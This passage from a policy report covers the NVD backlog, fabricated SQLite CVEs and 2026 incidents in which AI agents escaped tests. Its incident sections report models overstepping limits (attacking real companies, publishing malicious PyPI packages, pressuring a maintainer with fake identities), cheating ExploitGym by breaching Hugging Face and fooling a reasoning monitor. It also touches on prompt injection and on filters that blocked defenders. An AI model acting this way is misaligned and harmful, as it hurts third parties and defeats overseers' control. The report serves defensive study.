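Contract and funding problems contributed to the backlog, along with growth. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) dates the backlog to February 2024, when NIST's enrichment contract lapsed and the work almost stopped. NIST had known since July 2022 that its contractor could not take part in the renewal. CISA, which had provided about half of the database's funding in 2023, also ended its support.

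NIST signed a new contract in May 2024 but had no fully trained team until November. It promised to clear the backlog by the end of September, which would have required processing about 6,200 records a month. By the end of 2025 it had never processed more than 5,000 in a month, and the backlog had grown from 13,000 to over 27,000. Even urgent records were delayed, and NIST took longer than one weekday to enrich 34% of the 226 flaws that joined the KEV catalogue in this period before it had analysed them.

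Product lists take up most of the analysts' time. CISA began its own enrichment programme in May 2024 but dropped product lists that December, partly because they were slow to prepare. This left NIST as the only government source of them. Energy Central (2025) cites an Oracle security director's finding that only about 25% of the records added in January and February 2025 had a machine-readable product name. Someone who searches the database by product may therefore find nothing and conclude that the product is safe.

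Missing product lists probably hurt defenders more than attackers. An administrator with thousands of programs needs these lists to match new flaws against an inventory automatically. An attacker can pick one product and study its latest patch, as Mythos Preview did with Firefox.

Losing NIST's second severity scores matters less. The Office of Inspector General had pairs of its own specialists rate 69 flaws, and the two agreed on every component of the score for only eight. This is a strict test, since two ratings can differ in one component and still produce similar scores, but it suggests that NIST's score was often just another opinion. An AI model the inspectors tried was about as inconsistent.

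### One funder and one numbering system

Other organisations can enrich CVE records, but they all depend on the CVE programme to issue them. The US government has been the programme's only funder, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*. In April 2025, CISA extended MITRE's contract hours before it would have lapsed. The extension lasted 11 months (CPO Magazine). Without the extension, existing records would have stayed online, but MITRE would have added no new ones.

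Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program's 'Quality Era'* (2025) reports that members of the CVE Board, which helps manage the programme, announced a non-profit that could take it over. CISA replied in September 2025 that the programme's future belonged to CISA and that private owners would face conflicts of interest. In January 2026 the board learned there would be no "funding cliff", according to *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD*.

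The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs a separate European Union Vulnerability Database. It offers an alternative to some of NIST's work, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that it is also based on CVE numbers. It would therefore suffer too if MITRE stopped issuing them, and a false CVE record could spread to it.

### The invented SQLite flaws

In late July 2026 a new GitHub account published 55 vulnerability advisories. Many were about SQLite, a small database engine used in phones, browsers and many other programs. The rest were about libraw, which reads camera images, and ESP32-audioI2S, which plays sound on small devices. Berger's analysis for the security company JFrog, *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (2026), found that 54 of the advisories were fabricated, probably by a language model. The other described a real bug, but nobody had verified the details in its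 record.

It is unclear how many of the 54 reached the NVD. Berger examined six SQLite records there in full. Three had critical scores and three had high scores. Red Hat first gave one of the six the maximum score of 10.0, but had lowered it to 7.6 by the next day.

Two of the six records named functions that did not exist in the affected version of SQLite as the source of the flaw. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has 2,706 lines. One listed a later version as containing the fix, but the developers had not changed the relevant file in that version. Berger ran all six proofs of concept on official copies of SQLite with a sanitizer. Three ran normally, and SQLite rejected the other three as malformed before they could reach the supposedly flawed code.

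*Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026) explains how this could happen. MITRE and most other authorities that number flaws in other people's software trust whoever requests a number to have verified the flaw, because they often lack the money, software or equipment to do it themselves. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, SQLite's lead developer, Hipp (2026), wrote that MITRE did not try to contact the project.

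Berger also blames the decline of NIST's review since 2024. This is only partly convincing, because NIST never tested vulnerabilities. The six false records had severity scores, and some had an exact product version. More enrichment of that kind would have made them look more reliable.

MITRE rejected the whole batch on 31 July, two days after Hipp had warned SQLite's users. By then, several security companies had examined the records. The Linux company SUSE had run many of them through Claude, which classified them as fabricated. An invented flaw in an obscure project would attract less scrutiny and might stay in the database much longer.

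A project can gain control by becoming the numbering authority for its own software, as the developers of the download tool curl did in 2024. When a forum member suggested this, Hipp replied, "Yikes, that's a lot of process."

Dismissing every AI-written report would also be a mistake. AI tools found many real bugs in SQLite the same year, and release 3.53.4 consisted mostly of fixes for them, according to Voss.

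### Fake and malicious proofs of concept

Exploit code on GitHub can be as unreliable as the records. In 2022 Soufian El Yadmani and two colleagues at Leiden University checked about 47,000 repositories that offered proofs of concept for flaws from 2017 to 2021. They looked for signs of malice such as disguised code, infected program files and connections to known malicious addresses. They first reported such signs in 10.3% of the repositories, but lowered the figure to 1.9% in a revised version of the study. The result depends heavily on which signs count. Security researchers are obvious victims because they download and run attack code as part of their work.

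Other proofs of concept are harmless but do not exploit the flaw they are meant to demonstrate. In December 2025 Lachlan Davidson, who discovered a severe flaw in the web software React, warned that many of the published proofs of concept for it were not genuine. They worked only if a website's developer had deliberately made dangerous functions available to visitors. Anyone who built a practice target to suit such code would be testing an attack on a weakness they had added themselves, rather than on the original flaw.

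### Effects on training and test tasks

Researchers who turn CVEs into environments, as in CVE-Factory and CyberFactory, rely on the links and version numbers in the records. If a record lacks these details, researchers may skip a real flaw that they could have rebuilt.

NIST's new priorities could make such gaps more common in the records these researchers need. The researchers look for software with public source code, and many of the smaller open-source projects they have used, such as Lunary, probably fall outside the three groups. The loss is limited because numbering authorities and databases of open-source flaws can also supply the versions and flaw types. Tests built from OSS-Fuzz, including CyberGym, do not depend on the NVD.

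False details are harder to deal with, because an invented record can look better than a real one. Three of the six SQLite records had an exact product version in machine-readable form, compared with about a quarter of all new records in early 2025. On those figures, selecting only records with this field would roughly double the share of invented ones. All six came with a proof of concept, for which CVE-Factory awards extra points.

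Some checks would have exposed the SQLite records, and others would not:

| Check | Result for an invented flaw |
|---|---|
| Complete fields and a high severity score | Accepts it |
| Detector for AI-written text | Unreliable, because people also use AI to write up real flaws |
| Search for the cited functions and line numbers | Exposed three of the six SQLite records |
| Running the proof of concept on an official release | None of the six worked, but many real flaws also fail this check |
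| Differential check on two official releases | Rejects it, unless the input happens to trigger another flaw that the later release fixed |
| Differential check on software that an agent wrote | May accept it |

An automatic system that keeps only the flaws it can reproduce on official software will end up with few invented ones. But the flaws it discards aren't necessarily false. Suppose one record in 100 is invented and the system, like CVE-Genie, fails to reproduce 49% of the real ones. For every 100 records, it will fail on about 49 real flaws and one invented one, so a failure raises the probability that a record is false only from 1% to 2%. Someone would still have to read the source code, as Berger did, to tell a real flaw that is hard to reproduce from an invented one.

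The last row of the table is the most worrying for training. No input to the real program will trigger an invented flaw, so an agent asked to reproduce one has an incentive to imitate the software, as CVE-Factory's agents sometimes did. It could write a small imitation of SQLite that contains the flaw and a second copy without it, and the pair would pass a differential check. A model trained on the result would practise on a program that nobody uses. The people running the system can prevent this by downloading the official release themselves and stopping the agent from replacing it.

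If a test includes an invented flaw, no agent can exploit it. An agent that correctly reports that the flaw doesn't exist gets no credit, and one that fakes a success may fool a careless judge.

None of these checks detects malware in a working exploit. The differential check records only whether the flaw was triggered, so an exploit that also steals passwords would pass. A container with no internet access and no real passwords limits the damage, but agents that search the web for attack code need some internet access. The text of a record is also a risk. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker writes instructions into a CVE description for a language model to follow.

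### NIST's plans for AI

On 12 August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the database for AI, with responses due by 13 October. It asked which tasks are suitable for automation and which need human review. According to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), NIST also asked whether the current flaw numbers, product names and severity scores are good enough for AI use.

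NIST had already begun to automate enrichment. Its *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes V-etalon, a tool in development that uses AI to help enrich records. NIST intends to release the tool on GitHub. NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) announced a 17 September session on early results from an AI agent workflow at the database.

Automation could fill many of the empty fields, but *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* predicts that it would get some product names and version ranges wrong, and scanners would then treat those errors as fact. Later models trained on those entries could repeat the errors. The paper recommends that NIST publish error rates and label each field as AI-generated or reviewed by a person. People who build training environments could then choose to rely only on the reviewed fields. The labels would not have exposed the SQLite records, which were false before anyone enriched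 them.

Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied for the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, which proposes four structural changes to the whole CVE ecosystem. This wider scope makes sense because NIST cannot stop other organisations from creating false records. The Institute for Security and Technology's earlier report called for a new global catalogue with more open governance and money from other countries.

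CISA, which sponsors the CVE programme, published its own framework for better records in September. gHale (2026), in *Change on Horizon for CVE Program*, lists the framework's four areas as governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. The US government has also started Gold Eagle, a programme that uses AI to help coordinate work on vulnerabilities. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts called the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown but said it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

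## 2026: practice machines and tests that reached real systems

A practice machine has flaws that anyone can look up, often with a published walkthrough. This is harmless on a private network, but if the machine is exposed to the internet, a stranger can take it over within minutes and use it to reach whatever it is connected to. In 2026, practice applications and AI tests led to intrusions into real systems because people deployed the applications carelessly, a test gave agents real internet access, or agents went outside the test to get a better score.

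### Careless deployment

The instructions for Damn Vulnerable Web Application (DVWA), a practice application, tell users not to put it on an internet-facing server, because attackers will compromise it. Rapid7 gave similar advice about Metasploitable.

Pentera, a security testing company, studied what happens when people ignore this advice. According to Expert Insights' *54% of Exposed Training Apps Still Use Default Passwords* (2026), Pentera's researchers examined 1,926 deliberately vulnerable applications exposed to the internet, including copies of DVWA, OWASP Juice Shop, bWAPP and Hackazon. About 1,040, or 54%, still had their default passwords. The default passwords are more a sign of neglect than an added danger, since these applications have many other weaknesses by design.

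The greater danger came from the cloud accounts in which many of the applications ran. An administrator can give a virtual machine an identity with permission to use other parts of the account, such as stored files. An intruder who controls the machine gets the same permissions. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Pentera often found training applications connected to identities with more access than they needed. One copy of bWAPP gave access to file storage in a Google Cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed training apps are showing up in active cloud attacks*. Some machines set up for short demonstrations were still reachable months later. Before Pentera published the study, the owners fixed the problems it had reported.

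Pentera (2026) reports signs that attackers had already entered about 20% of the exposed environments, including cryptocurrency-mining software. Some of the affected companies were in the Fortune 500, and others sold security products. SiliconANGLE's *Pentera Labs warns vulnerable demo apps are being actively exploited* (2026) also says that attackers used the applications to take over whole cloud accounts. The evidence for that is weaker, because mining requires control of only one machine and Pentera's own researchers appear to have discovered the specific cases of wider access. Pentera's study looked only at exposed applications, so it doesn't show what share of all practice machines people leave online.

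Ordinary isolation would have prevented nearly all of this. Strangers cannot reach an application on a private network, and an intruder who breaks into an application without cloud permissions gains access only to the machine it runs on. Deleting the machine after the class or demonstration removes both risks.

Testers of AI agents have been careless in a similar way. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

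In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. This is very likely right, since an agent that cannot reach a real company cannot attack one by mistake. But this kind of configuration mistake is easy to miss. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts before announcing three of the incidents in July, and found the fourth only in August, in transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

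Anthropic at first attributed the three incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models had regularly described the real internet as a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Mythos 5 had seen considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed parts of the exercise and made that evidence clearer, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but attacked about as often as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 reacted more strongly when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and it attacked much less often.

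### Deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, connected its agents to the internet on purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it did so because a capable human attacker would have internet access and because the agents needed to download tools. AISI also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It tested seven models on a challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs altogether.

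Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in ten of those runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The model also sent messages and files to other people to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

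Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, taking 17 of the actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, taking the other two. These counts are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs were not independent. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says some actions had a limited effect. It attributes this outcome largely to human caution. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's staff ended every run within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but by then the behaviour had been going on for three days.

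In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the intended limits to succeed. AISI also had not told the agents to stay away from real people, because it did not think this necessary for models with alignment training. These mistakes do not fully explain the problem, since Mythos 5 behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

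Complete isolation would have prevented these actions, but it would also have removed the internet access that real attackers have. AISI has instead chosen finer controls over which connections an agent can make. A list of permitted websites solves only part of the problem, because an agent can use a site such as GitHub both to download useful tools and to contact the people who maintain them. Testers might need to let an agent download from the site but not post to it. Many tests could do without live access if testers installed the likely tools beforehand. Cutting off the web, as Ding and Wu did to prevent cheating, also keeps agents away from real targets.

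AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. It was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October.

### What the replays showed

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the AISI test as a simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

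These results make it unlikely that the incident was an innocent misunderstanding, but we cannot tell from the replays what the model believed in July. A model's answer to a direct question may differ from what influenced its actions during the task. The people in the replays were also in fact simulated, so a model that treated them as simulated was right, even if its reasons were bad.

In Anthropic's recreation of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they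 recognise a test. If recognition explains most of the difference, the lower rate gives little reassurance about how these models would behave in a test accidentally connected to the real internet.

False claims that a target is simulated can also mislead software that monitors for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic tried a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run. It missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's separate monitors for blocking actions during a run reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

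### Pursuing a score outside the test

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the test of turning known flaws into working exploits, on several models without its usual safeguards. OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's solutions. Some of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

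The agents obtained some private data and credentials from Hugging Face. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research network, four accounts on other services and a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. Hugging Face repaired the affected systems and found no sign that its public models or datasets had changed, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company responded by quarantining the research model, pausing some training and strengthening the isolation of its test environments. It now requires monitoring of the models' written reasoning in all trial-and-error training and all tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

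The incident is evidence that skills measured on undefended practice targets can also work against a company with a security team. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, but only after the agents had run code on dozens of its servers. One case cannot show how often such an attack would succeed, and these agents used an unusually large amount of computation.

ExploitGym's difficulty helps explain why the agents looked elsewhere. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Such tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Some may be impossible, since the ExploitGym paper says that not every flaw is expected to allow code execution. An agent trained to keep trying has little reason to give up on an impossible task. In one of the Anthropic incidents, an early version of Claude Opus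 4.6 did try to abort its exercise, but could not, and then broke into outside systems.

Most of OpenAI's agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. Some had read online that ExploitGym also checks whether an agent used the intended flaw, and they kept attacking Hugging Face to try to satisfy this check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the extra attacks could not have improved their scores.

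Unlike the owners of the exposed training applications, OpenAI had tried to isolate the test. Its agents got past the restrictions by exploiting flaws in other software, which is close to the skill ExploitGym measures. Stronger isolation leaves an agent fewer flaws to exploit and can prevent one broken barrier from opening a route to the internet. But testers cannot be sure they have removed every flaw, and a more capable agent may find one they missed.

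Isolation also doesn't change how the agent behaves. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal program and instructions. But a big evaluation involves many attempts, so even a rare behaviour could recur. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It improved that monitoring with knowledge of the incident, though, so the monitoring may work less well against a different kind of attack. People also have to act on the warnings. In late May, weeks before the intrusion, an OpenAI team had noticed agents with forbidden internet access.

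### New entries from a test of old flaws

ExploitGym consists of flaws that were already public, but running it led to new entries in the public databases. The agents used two flaws that CISA then added to the KEV catalogue in late August, one in the Linux kernel and one in Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing and distributing software packages. *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reports both additions.

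Paganini (2026) explains in *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* that the agents found a public exploit for the kernel flaw and adapted it to OpenAI's systems. Fang and colleagues had tried to isolate this step with GPT-4 two years earlier, but in this case nobody had set the flaw as a task or prepared the target for an attack. OpenAI was running a vulnerable kernel on a machine that its agents could reach, and updating it would have blocked that particular attack.

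The Artifactory flaw did add a record to the public databases. Intruder's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026), a tracking page, says the record was published on 12 August, after the intrusion, and added to KEV on 27 August. The flaw's severity score is only 5.3, or "medium", so an administrator who patched the highest-scoring flaws first would probably have left it for later. The KEV listing gave US federal agencies until 10 September to deal with it. If CISA based the listing on OpenAI's report alone, the listing does not mean that criminals were using the flaw. But it gave other Artifactory users a reason to fix the flaw before any criminals exploited it.

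## 2024 to 2026: decisions on who may have the exploits, environments and models

When CISA listed the Artifactory flaw, it warned administrators but also showed attackers where to look. Researchers who build training and test environments face the same conflict and have more they could release, because one flaw can now yield everything from a database record to a trained model. They can publish or withhold each item separately.

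| Item | What defenders lose if it is withheld | What attackers lose |
|---|---|---|
| CVE record | The warning, and the number that scanners use to match the flaw to installed software | A pointer to the flaw and to the code change that fixed it |
| Patch | The repair | The exact place and nature of the mistake |
| Proof of concept | A way to test whether a repair works | A step that agents can now often redo |
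| Full exploit | Proof of how serious the flaw is, and a test of other defences | The most expensive step |
| Runnable environment | A safe place to test patches, detection rules and agents | The labour of installation, and practice with automatic feedback |
| Trajectories | Examples for training repair models, and evidence for checking published scores | Training data that shows what successful attacks look like |
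| Trained model | A tool that runs on private code without anyone's permission | Skill that carries over to new flaws |

Anyone who has the patch and the affected software can try to rebuild the proof of concept and the exploit, so withholding them mostly means that an attacker has to pay to make new ones. This cost about $260 per working exploit for GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym and about $2,000 for Mythos Preview on Windows. Defenders who need the same exploit for a legitimate test have to pay too.

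One company's decision to keep exploits secret also matters less if a competitor's model can exploit the same flaws. Wang and colleagues found that Mythos Preview exploited 91 of the 120 ExploitGym flaws that GPT-5.5 exploited. If OpenAI had kept all of GPT-5.5's exploits secret, someone with Mythos Preview could still have exploited most of those flaws.

### What the research teams released

Fang and colleagues withheld only their prompt, at OpenAI's request. The prompt was about a page long, so a skilled attacker could have written a substitute.

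Luo and colleagues published the code of CVE-Factory, the environments and the trained models. As safeguards, they left out flaws without a patch, altered the riskiest proofs of concept so that attackers could not easily use them, and released the data under a research-only licence. The alterations are limited because the test in each environment has to run an attack that works on the unpatched software.

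Yang and colleagues released the CyberFactory pipeline, its training tasks and OpenAegis, the model that learned to trigger flaws. They hope that the release will let others study useful defensive skills and check where the model's abilities come from. Such access is valuable because companies seldom publish the training data of their strongest models. In a footnote, they warn that the model carries risks and that "users should be verified on intended usage", but they leave the verification to whoever passes the model on.

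According to *When the Model Cheats by Hacking the Exam* (Huang, 2026), anyone can download ExploitGym's code from GitHub and use it for any purpose, including commercially, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The first release contains 869 of the 898 tasks.

ExploitGym includes only patched flaws and does not supply a finished exploit for each. For some of the Linux kernel flaws, Wang and colleagues started from full exploits submitted to kernelCTF, a Google reward programme. They cut each exploit down to an input that only triggers the flaw, and removed the exploitation details from its description. Google still publishes the originals, so these cuts do more to keep solutions out of the test than to keep exploits from criminals. Someone who downloads ExploitGym gets hundreds of crashes and an environment in which to practise turning them into attacks.

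If ExploitGym had been withheld, someone else might soon have built a similar test. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), Nico Schiller at the Max Planck Institute had already begun a prototype when a CyberGym researcher visited to give a talk. The two groups found they were planning the same thing and decided to work together.

The ExploitBench team asks people not to train models on its test with reinforcement learning, according to SourcePulse's *exploitbench*, a summary of the project's documentation. Such training would make the scores meaningless and could teach a model to write browser exploits.

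Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, mainly because of the model's skill at exploits, but published SCONE-bench, a test of how much money a model can steal in simulation from smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that hold funds). The test's cases came from a collection of real thefts, so publishing it revealed few new methods, whereas releasing the model would have given attackers a new ability. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulation from 12 of the cases.

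### Which limits survive a download

Leaving material out of a release is the only one of these limits that still works after a download. A licence can deter a university or a company that has a reputation to lose and can be sued, but it will not stop a criminal group or an intelligence agency. Nobody can see whether a stranger has trained a model on ExploitBench, or has checked the identity of the people using their copy of OpenAegis.

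A model's refusals are also weak protection once people have the model itself, because they can train it further until it stops refusing. Some models may rarely refuse to begin with. In ExploitGym, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 declined on safety grounds in only 23 tasks. Size is more of an obstacle. OpenAegis has 397 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At one byte each, they fill nearly all the memory of five 80-gigabyte processors, and running the model takes more. This is too much for an ordinary home computer, but anyone with a moderate budget can rent machines with enough memory.

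Luo and colleagues left unpatched flaws out of their data but published CVE-Factory, the program that turns CVE records into environments. Someone else could run it on the excluded flaws, or rebuild a proof of concept that the team had altered. CVE-Factory's agents run on Claude, so Anthropic could block some of that work, but an attacker could switch to an open model, probably with a lower success rate.

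Researchers would keep more control by running the vulnerable machines themselves and letting others attack them over a network, as Hack The Box does. They could then check identities, log the attacks and close accounts. But outsiders could not inspect the tasks. Ding and Wu found faults in 338 CyberGym tasks because they had the environments and could examine every one. Such faults in a private test could distort published scores for years.

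### Vetted access to the strongest models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can decide for each request what the model will do and for whom. OpenAI and Anthropic both use automatic filters that block many security requests, but relax them for users they have vetted.

OpenAI's filters make a large difference, at least against an attacker who does not try to evade them. When Wang and colleagues switched the filters back on in ExploitGym, they stopped GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2% of attempts. In the rest, the model never got beyond studying the target. The researchers did not disguise their requests, but a real attacker would.

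OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates three levels of access with the React flaw for which many published proofs of concept had been false. The user gives the model the CVE record and React's announcement and asks for a working exploit. GPT-5.5 with its normal filters refuses and offers a version scanner or detection rules instead. For a vetted user, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. It still refuses if that user asks it to attack a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group, accepts that request.

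OpenAI describes GPT-5.5-Cyber as more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not significantly more capable. The example therefore illustrates a difference in permissions and is not evidence that the exploit would work on the real React. The target appears in the model's summary as a "vulnerable RSC-like server" (RSC is the affected part of React), which suggests that the model attacked an imitation, as agents did in ReproBench.

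By late November 2026 OpenAI had renamed the programme Daybreak Trusted Access and divided it into two tiers above the standard service:

| Tier | Who can get it | Intended work | Filters on GPT-6.2, the newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Secure programming, code review, patching | Standard |
| Blue | Approved adults, companies and governments | Assessing flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | Standard |
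| Red | Approved businesses | Authorised attacks and controlled research on flaws | Relaxed |

Blue relaxes the filters on several older models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but the standard filters stay in place until someone switches to the relaxed ones. OpenAI forbids approved users to resell their access or build it into products for customers. A stolen account would give a thief the same permissions, so since June OpenAI has required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use stronger login protection.

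Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program. The company's *Real-time cyber safeguards* describes a change from one level of access to three (Defense, Red Team and Specialized), beginning with Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Organisations that use Anthropic's API or enterprise plan can apply for any level, while customers on cheaper plans can apply only for Defense. Nobody needs approval to review code, patch known flaws or sort security alerts.

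Project Glasswing is more selective. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more. The plan depends on a temporary lead over attackers. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this class to become widely available within six to 12 months, and Xiaomi has since reported an ExploitGym score close to Mythos Preview's.

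### Defenders without access

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company's security staff had to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the intruding agents. They first sent the material to leading commercial models, whose filters blocked it because it contained real attack commands. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes the company's complaint that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model they ran on their own machines. Willison calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure.

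The case is good evidence that filters can obstruct the response to a real emergency. It is weaker evidence that they help attackers, because the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, running with the filters off for a test. An ordinary criminal would have met the same filters as Hugging Face and could have switched to the same open model.

Vetting is supposed to solve this problem, and OpenAI lists incident response among the uses of its Blue tier. But a company has to be approved before it needs help, or very quickly once it does. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters blocked a researcher in the morning and its staff approved them three hours later. It suggests that published work and a link to a known organisation help an application, but a student or lone volunteer may have neither.

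Other defenders do not get full access for formal reasons, such as the tool they use, the country they are in or the fact that they apply as individuals. A user in *Cyber blocks*, a discussion on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, could not apply for approval after Anthropic blocked their requests, because Cursor did not yet support the programme. Anthropic now accepts applications through some outside tools, but not for Specialized access, according to its page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. According to mythos.one, a website about the Mythos models, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to vetted organisations in the United States in September. Under OpenAI's rules, an individual who applies for Blue still gets the standard filters on GPT-6.2.

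The gap matters most for open-source software, which large companies depend on and volunteers often maintain. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* argues that the best security tools must not go only to organisations with money and staff, and presents Glasswing as a way to get them to maintainers. A programme with about 200 partners can reach the most important projects but will miss most of the small ones, including many like those researchers have used to build environments.

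Privacy concerns can also deter defenders from using hosted models. An earlier version of Anthropic's programme required customers to let the company retain their data, which is awkward for someone investigating stolen passwords. Hugging Face gave privacy as a second reason for using its own machines. According to SC Media, Hugging Face advises defenders to test a capable model on their own infrastructure before an incident. Defenders can follow that advice only if developers keep releasing capable open models, which attackers can also download.

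Easier access would help these people, but it would also give dishonest applicants and account thieves more chances. The companies have not published figures on how many legitimate users they refuse or how many malicious ones they approve, so outsiders cannot judge whether the present balance is right.

### Rules that inform governments first

Governments have also decided who learns of a flaw first. Under a Chinese regulation in force since September 2021, the maker of a network product must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has fixed it, and may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business, whose engineer had reported the severe Log4j flaw to its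 American maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

The rule's official purpose is to get flaws fixed, but it also gives the state information it could use for attacks. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of zero-days, although timing alone cannot prove this. Better models make the early notice more valuable, because an agency that can turn a description into an exploit within hours could have one well before the maker has a patch.

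The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a narrower reporting duty, which applies from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must report a flaw only after learning that attackers are using it. The manufacturer then has 24 hours to send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

Dozens of security experts objected to a draft of this rule in 2023. They warned that governments would collect details of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse or hackers could steal. The rule covers only exploited flaws, so at least one attacker must already have a working method. That weakens the objection, but a leak could still help many more attackers. In exceptional cases, the final law also lets the national team delay sharing a report with other countries.

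Neither rule does much about the patch gap, because both apply to the days before a fix or a public warning exists, and the agents in the Firefox and Windows experiments started from the fix.

### Earlier deadlines and later details

Researchers who find a flaw often give the maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. Wang and colleagues promise to do the same if ExploitGym reveals new flaws. Since 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, has usually waited 30 days after a timely patch before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the patch. In 2025 it also began naming the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw.

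AI is a reason to shorten the 90-day deadline. In Rescorla's formula, publishing a flaw is worthwhile if attackers are likely enough to find it independently. That likelihood should rise when researchers and attackers can run similar models on the same code, so keeping the flaw secret becomes less safe each week. But a shorter deadline helps only if the software's maker can meet it. If a volunteer cannot write and test a patch in 30 days, publishing the flaw on day 31 exposes every user to attack.

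The case for delaying details has weakened for software with readable patches. Mythos Preview wrote eight Firefox exploits without the advisory or the original triggering input, so withholding both for another 30 days would have achieved little. A delay should help more with routers and medical devices, because agents struggle to get their software running. Owners of these devices are also slow to update them, so 30 days may be too short.

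### The case for open publication

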